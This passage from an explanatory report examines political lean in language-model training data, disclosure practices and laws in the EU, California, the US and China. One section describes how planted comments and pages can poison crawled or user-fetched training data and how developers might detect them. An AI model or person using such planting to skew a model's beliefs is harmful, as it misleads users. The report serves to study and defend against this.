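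The second defence is to check where text came from and give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. This could also affect the political balance of the data. Blogs supplied 17 per cent of the right-leaning documents from OLMo 2's largest sources and 12 per cent of the left-leaning ones. If all of these blogs had open comments and a developer halved their weight, a left-to-right ratio of 2 would rise to about 2.05. The change is small, but developers should check for it in an audit.

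Blocking particular websites, as TildeOpen's developers did with the Pravda network, is simpler but misses copies on other sites. Most of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was in such copies, so a developer would also have to search for its wording.

Text can also enter training data through users' conversations. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site may block a company's training crawler but allow the one that fetches pages for users. If the company trains on conversations that include those pages, the site's text can end up in the data. OpenAI states in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it may train on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings. A page planted for search engines to find could enter the data the same way, and a check of crawler records would miss it.

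The third defence is to compare successive crawls of the same page and flag comments that appeared in between. Genuine discussions also gain comments over time, so a new comment is weak evidence by itself. Similar comments that appear on hundreds of sites between two crawls would be more suspicious. The method fails if the planted text was already there at the first crawl, or if the crawler never returns.

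Website owners can reduce the problem at its source by requiring people to log in, limiting how often they can post and moderating comments. Many pages with comments run on a few platforms such as WordPress, so changing one platform's default settings, which AI companies do not control, could protect many sites.

### Should the data be politically balanced?

People who agree on how to measure a corpus can still disagree about what it should contain. Equal shares of left- and right-leaning text are the easiest target to check, and a company can adopt that target without deciding which side is correct. Many people would not want a private company to make that decision for millions of users. The company would still have to define the sides, however. Limiting the balance to mainstream views would answer Ceron and colleagues' objection about defences of Nazism, but someone would then have to decide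 what counts as mainstream in each country.

The democratic argument for matching public opinion is that people who write a lot online should not have extra influence over a tool that everyone uses. But developers have to choose which public to match. In the earlier example, 64 documents in the corpus support rent control and 36 oppose it. The invented survey in that example found that 64 per cent of all adults and 52 per cent of voters support the policy, so matching adults requires no change, while matching voters means dropping 25 of the supporting documents. Surveys also cover only a fraction of the subjects in a corpus, and the majority's view is a poor guide to how much a model should learn about a minority's rights.

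A third position is that developers should choose sources for their factual reliability and accept whatever political balance results. False claims harm users whichever side they favour, and fact-checkers can identify them without settling political arguments. This is a good rule for claims about crime rates or election procedures, but it is less helpful on questions of value, such as the proper size of the welfare state. Selecting for reliability can also shift the political balance. In OLMo 2's more selective corpus, news outlets supplied a much larger share of the left-leaning documents than of the right-leaning ones, so giving news more weight there would have increased the left's share.

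Ceron and colleagues prefer disclosure without balancing, arguing that a developer should document the composition of the data so that others can trace a model's behaviour back to it. Critics can reply that publishing a lean does not remove it, and that most users will never read the documentation. However, the other three goals need the same information, because a developer cannot equalise, match or verify what no one has measured. Disclosure would also let companies pursue different goals openly and let researchers test which of them works.

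### What developers publish in 2026

Fully open projects such as Olmo 3 already publish most of what disclosure requires, including the corpus, the filtering code and the mixing proportions. Releasing only a model's parameters does not disclose these. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all offered their main models for download, averaged 30. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

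The average score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from new indicators and a different set of companies. But Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Companies have since published more documents about their data, largely because European law now requires a public summary. By early December 2026, researchers in Dublin had found 80 summaries and graded most of them from A+ to F on the AI Accountability Lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*. They also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but for which they could find none. The table gives the grades for some of the models.

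| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

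The grades are the researchers' own, not a regulator's, and cover documentation in general rather than political content. The gaps they point to are still relevant. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers named Common Crawl without saying which versions they had used, and that none listed the websites they had crawled.

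OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, for example, reveals little about the political content of the training data. The company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl data, and a crawling period from about March 2013 to May 2026. In the section for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of sites, such as academic repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". It does not mention news sites, though the last category could include them. It also does not give each source's share of the data or any measure of political or demographic content.

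OpenAI also says that it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data, but it doesn't say how much. Liu and colleagues found that a political lean can pass from one model to another even through non-political answers. Knowing the share of model-written text would therefore help researchers judge whether GPT-6 Astra could have inherited GPT-5.5's left lean.

Companies could publish much of the missing information without releasing any copyrighted text. A table of the largest sources, with their shares before and after filtering, would let researchers estimate the balance of news outlets and compare models. Ceron and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require more such detail, including developers' reasons for selecting their data.

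## What do laws require of training data?

The European Union and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and a US federal order sets political conditions for the language models that government agencies buy. European and American rules do not require developers to measure how much of a corpus leans left or right. China requires developers to screen training text for political content that the state forbids.

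A hypothetical chatbot helps to compare these rules. Its developer trained it on Common Crawl and on pages collected by the company's own crawler. The corpus has twice as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, and a quality filter has removed much of the writing by rural and less educated people. The chatbot tends to favour rent control and works less well for people whose writing resembles what the filter removed.

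### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The most detailed data rules in the EU's AI Act are in Article 10, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must examine their data for biases that could endanger people, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 10* page.

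These duties do not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moved the start date for many high-risk systems, including hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until 2028.

Article 10 would not cover the hypothetical chatbot as a general assistant, but it would apply if the company sold a version for hiring. The developer would then have to check whether the data represented rural applicants well enough. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. That could include a campaign's persuasion bot, but not a general chatbot, which isn't intended to influence votes even if some of its answers do.

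Article 10 covers political bias mainly as a form of discrimination. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds that include political opinion, so a hiring tool that gave conservatives lower scores would be a clear concern. A chatbot that argues for rent control does not raise the same concern, because it does not treat anyone worse for their opinions.

To test a system for political discrimination, a developer needs to know people's politics, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive data. The original AI Act allowed developers to use such data to detect bias only in high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI extended this permission to other systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). A chatbot's developer may therefore be able to use volunteers' party preferences to test whether the chatbot serves conservatives and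 liberals equally well, but the Omnibus does not require this test.

### What Europe's public summary leaves out

Article 53, which covers general-purpose models, does apply to ordinary chatbots. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it, even if the model is free and open. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

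Companies must publish a summary of their training content using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). One aim of the template is to help businesses that build on a model assess the diversity of the model's data. This matters for Article 10 because a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model may never see the pretraining corpus.

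The template is poorly suited to that aim. The hypothetical developer would report the size of its text data by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Corpora of 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens would fall in the same range. The developer would have to name Common Crawl, because the template requires this for any public dataset that makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type. It would also have to indicate how it chose the pages it used, but only in general terms.

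The developer would list the top 10 per cent of websites scraped by its own crawler, by amount of content. Smaller companies could list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 sites, whichever is lower. The list would not have to give each site's share, so readers could not tell whether a newspaper had supplied a thousand articles or a million. The list would not cover the sites in Common Crawl. For licensed data, the developer would state only whether it had signed agreements with rights holders and whether the agreements covered text, images or other media.

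The European Commission says companies do not have to disclose "the exact mix and composition of data sources". They must describe demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. If the hypothetical developer removed enough left-leaning documents to reach political parity, its new summary could be almost identical to the old one.

The mandatory parts of the summary also exclude text that a chatbot finds by searching the web while answering a question, unless the model is trained on it. So even a complete summary would not help trace planted falsehoods that a chatbot found through search.

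A well-completed form can still contain little information. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored five early documents on up to 242 points, with important points weighted more heavily. Bria AI, which makes an image model, got an A for usefulness, but it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. Microsoft's Phi-4 got an F. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether it trained on public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

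The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Accountability Lab reports that the Office is also investigating whether companies have complied with the summary rule. In August, the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but its list now also includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance.

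The AI Office can obtain information that the public cannot see. Most providers must keep technical documentation that covers how they filtered their data and, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess "systemic risks", and the Act's introductory text mentions risks to democratic processes. The Office could use these powers to ask the hypothetical developer about its two-to-one ratio, but the Act does not limit that ratio or require the developer to calculate it.

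### California's disclosure law

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems that are available to Californians and were released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material. None of the 12 topics concerns political content or the representation of social groups.

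AB 2013 covers data used for pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, according to the definitions in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. That scope is useful for studying political lean because Olmo 3's post-training data had a larger left-leaning imbalance than its web text.

Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. The hypothetical developer would therefore have to mention its quality filter. It could truthfully say that the filter was meant to improve the chatbot's answers, without mentioning that the filter removed much of the writing by rural people.

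Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law does not define "high-level". Companies have interpreted the term broadly. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and groups their data into a few sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. A similar disclosure from the hypothetical developer would not reveal a political imbalance.

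AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it under California's Unfair Competition Law, and its Justice Department has requested money to do so.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, declined to suspend it while the case continued. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in effect, and no court has yet ruled finally on whether it is constitutional.

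### The federal order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, but leaves companies free to sell other models to the public. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

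The order is mainly about outputs. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's Founding Fathers in images. The order tells officials to let vendors show their neutrality through documents such as a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), specifications and test results. Where practicable, officials should also avoid demanding a model's parameters or other sensitive technical data.

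The White House budget office issued the procurement guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. It told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary document called a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. An agency that needs more detail can ask about training methods and tests for bias. A data card might describe the corpus, but neither the order nor the guidance requires a count of left-leaning and right-leaning documents.

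An agency considering the hypothetical chatbot would therefore look mainly at its answers and paperwork. The two-to-one ratio would not by itself break the neutrality principle, because the developer chose pages for their effect on test scores, not their politics. But if the chatbot kept arguing for rent control, the agency might suspect that this was intentional. After giving the vendor time to fix the problem, the agency could end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

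The neutrality principle is hard to apply because it depends on the developer's intent. A political lean breaches the principle if the developer introduced it deliberately, but not if it is a by-product of data selection, and the chatbot's answers do not show which happened. Training records would be better evidence, but the guidance does not require agencies to collect them.

### How China defines acceptable data

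China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China. Developers must use data from lawful sources, respect copyright and personal information, and take effective measures to improve the data's truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. A draft from April 2023 would have required developers to guarantee these qualities.

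The Measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. When developers select data, they must take steps to prevent discrimination, including discrimination by ethnicity, religion, sex, region and occupation.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document, TC260-003, that turned these principles into numerical tests. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, a developer had to check each source before and after collecting from it, and could not use a source if more than 5 per cent of its content was "illegal or unhealthy". The developer then had to have people inspect at least 4,000 random items from the whole corpus, and 96 per cent of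 those items had to pass. It also had to check at least a tenth of the corpus with keyword lists or classifiers, and 98 per cent of that sample had to pass.

The 5 per cent rule can exclude far more text than the state objects to. Suppose a developer has two newspaper archives of 100,000 articles each, one from a state newspaper and one from Taiwan. If 6,000 of the articles from Taiwan argue for independence, the developer must reject the whole Taiwanese archive, including 94,000 articles about other subjects. The state newspaper's share of the news text then rises from 50 to 100 per cent.

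A demand for "accurate" data can have the same effect if it is applied more strictly to dissidents' blogs than to state newspapers. The government that controls the press also supervises the developers, and its rules list false information alongside subversion and damage to the country's image. A truthful account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 could fail the screening, while an official history that omits the killings would pass. The requirement for "diversity" does not correct this, because the technical document defines it as several sources for each language and type of data, not several political viewpoints.

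The state tests a chatbot's answers as well as its training data. The 2024 document required at least 500 test questions that a chatbot should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history. The chatbot had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so a developer could not pass by making it avoid politics altogether.

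The hypothetical chatbot's developer would have to find and remove criticism of China's political system, while the balance between the American left and right would matter little. The developer would also have to take measures against regional discrimination, but it would not have to count how much rural writing the corpus contains. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can demand details of the sources, size and types of training data, but the developer does not have to publish them.

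### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Who it covers | What developers must disclose | Must they measure political content or group representation? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 10; applies to hiring tools and similar systems from December 2027 | High-risk systems | Data practices, in documents for regulators | Group representation where relevant to the system's use; not political balance | Mostly the developer, then national authorities |
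| EU public summary; enforceable since August 2026 | General-purpose models | Main datasets, top crawled websites, broad size ranges | No | AI Office |
| California's AB 2013; in effect, appeal pending | Generative AI available to Californians | High-level summary covering 12 topics | No | Probably the state Justice Department |
| US federal order; issued July 2025, agency policies due March 2026 | Language models that federal agencies buy | Usage policy, model or data card, user guidance | No, but agencies judge the neutrality of outputs | The agency buying the model |
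| China's Interim Measures; took effect August 2023 | Public services in mainland China | Data sources, size, types and labelling rules, on request from regulators | Forbidden political content, yes; group representation, no | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

### Trade secrets and summaries too vague to audit

AI companies argue that even a summary can reveal valuable information. xAI called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In its appeal, the company argued that a partial list of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

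California's lawyers reply that the law requires only general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Legislators had already weakened the bill to address this concern. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that an earlier version required a description of each dataset.

Other critics think that such compromises have made the summaries too vague. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed that companies disclose the exact size and composition of their datasets, and it objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the EU settled for broad ranges. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares data summaries to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

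The European Commission says that the EU AI Act requires a summary of training data and also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. The Commission can revise the template for the summary, and companies may publish more than the minimum.

Developers could disclose more about the political balance of their training data without revealing much to competitors. For example, a developer could report that its corpus has 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, along with the method and error rates, without naming its sources. That figure would help researchers more than an incomplete list of websites, and competitors could not use it to find good data. The trade-secret objection is stronger against publishing every source and its exact weight.

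### Free speech and official viewpoints

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, because the law compels the company to describe how it develops Grok. According to Popular AI, xAI wants the judges to use the most demanding constitutional test, strict scrutiny. California would then have to show that it had a compelling reason for the law and had tailored the law closely to that reason. California argues that the summaries are ordinary product information, which it calls "classic commercial speech" in a filing quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). States have more freedom to regulate such speech. Judge Bernal provisionally agreed that the disclosures were likely commercial speech and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

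Not all free-speech advocates side with the company. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which litigates free-speech cases, filed a brief arguing that the public needs more information about how AI systems work. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes transparency laws as a way to break large companies' monopoly on that information.

A law that made companies report the political lean of their data would be harder to defend. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered another California law, which required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court ruled that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment, partly because they made companies take positions on contested political categories. "Left-leaning" is a similar category. Lawmakers might reduce the problem by letting each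 company choose and explain its own definitions, but the results would be hard to compare.

The federal order raises a different problem, because it concerns the views a model expresses. Its main defence is that the government is a customer and can choose what it buys, just as an agency can refuse a biased training manual. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not promote, but names no conservative equivalent. Critics can argue that it therefore favours one viewpoint instead of setting a neutral standard.

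The order could also affect people who never use a government chatbot. Training a separate model for federal agencies is expensive, so a company might change the model it sells to everyone. In a 2013 case about funding for work against AIDS, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not use grants to control what recipients said outside the funded programme. The budget office's guidance reduces this risk by accepting disclosure and leaving vendors some choice over how to comply. A company could meet many of the requirements with a separate system prompt for agencies.

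China's rules are the clearest case of state control over viewpoints because they prohibit even peaceful criticism of the political system. The government that writes the rules is also the main target of that criticism, and a developer or researcher who thinks the official account is wrong has no independent regulator to appeal to. Defenders of the rules can point out that every country bans some content, and the EU's template also asks companies how they remove illegal material, such as terrorist content, from their training data.
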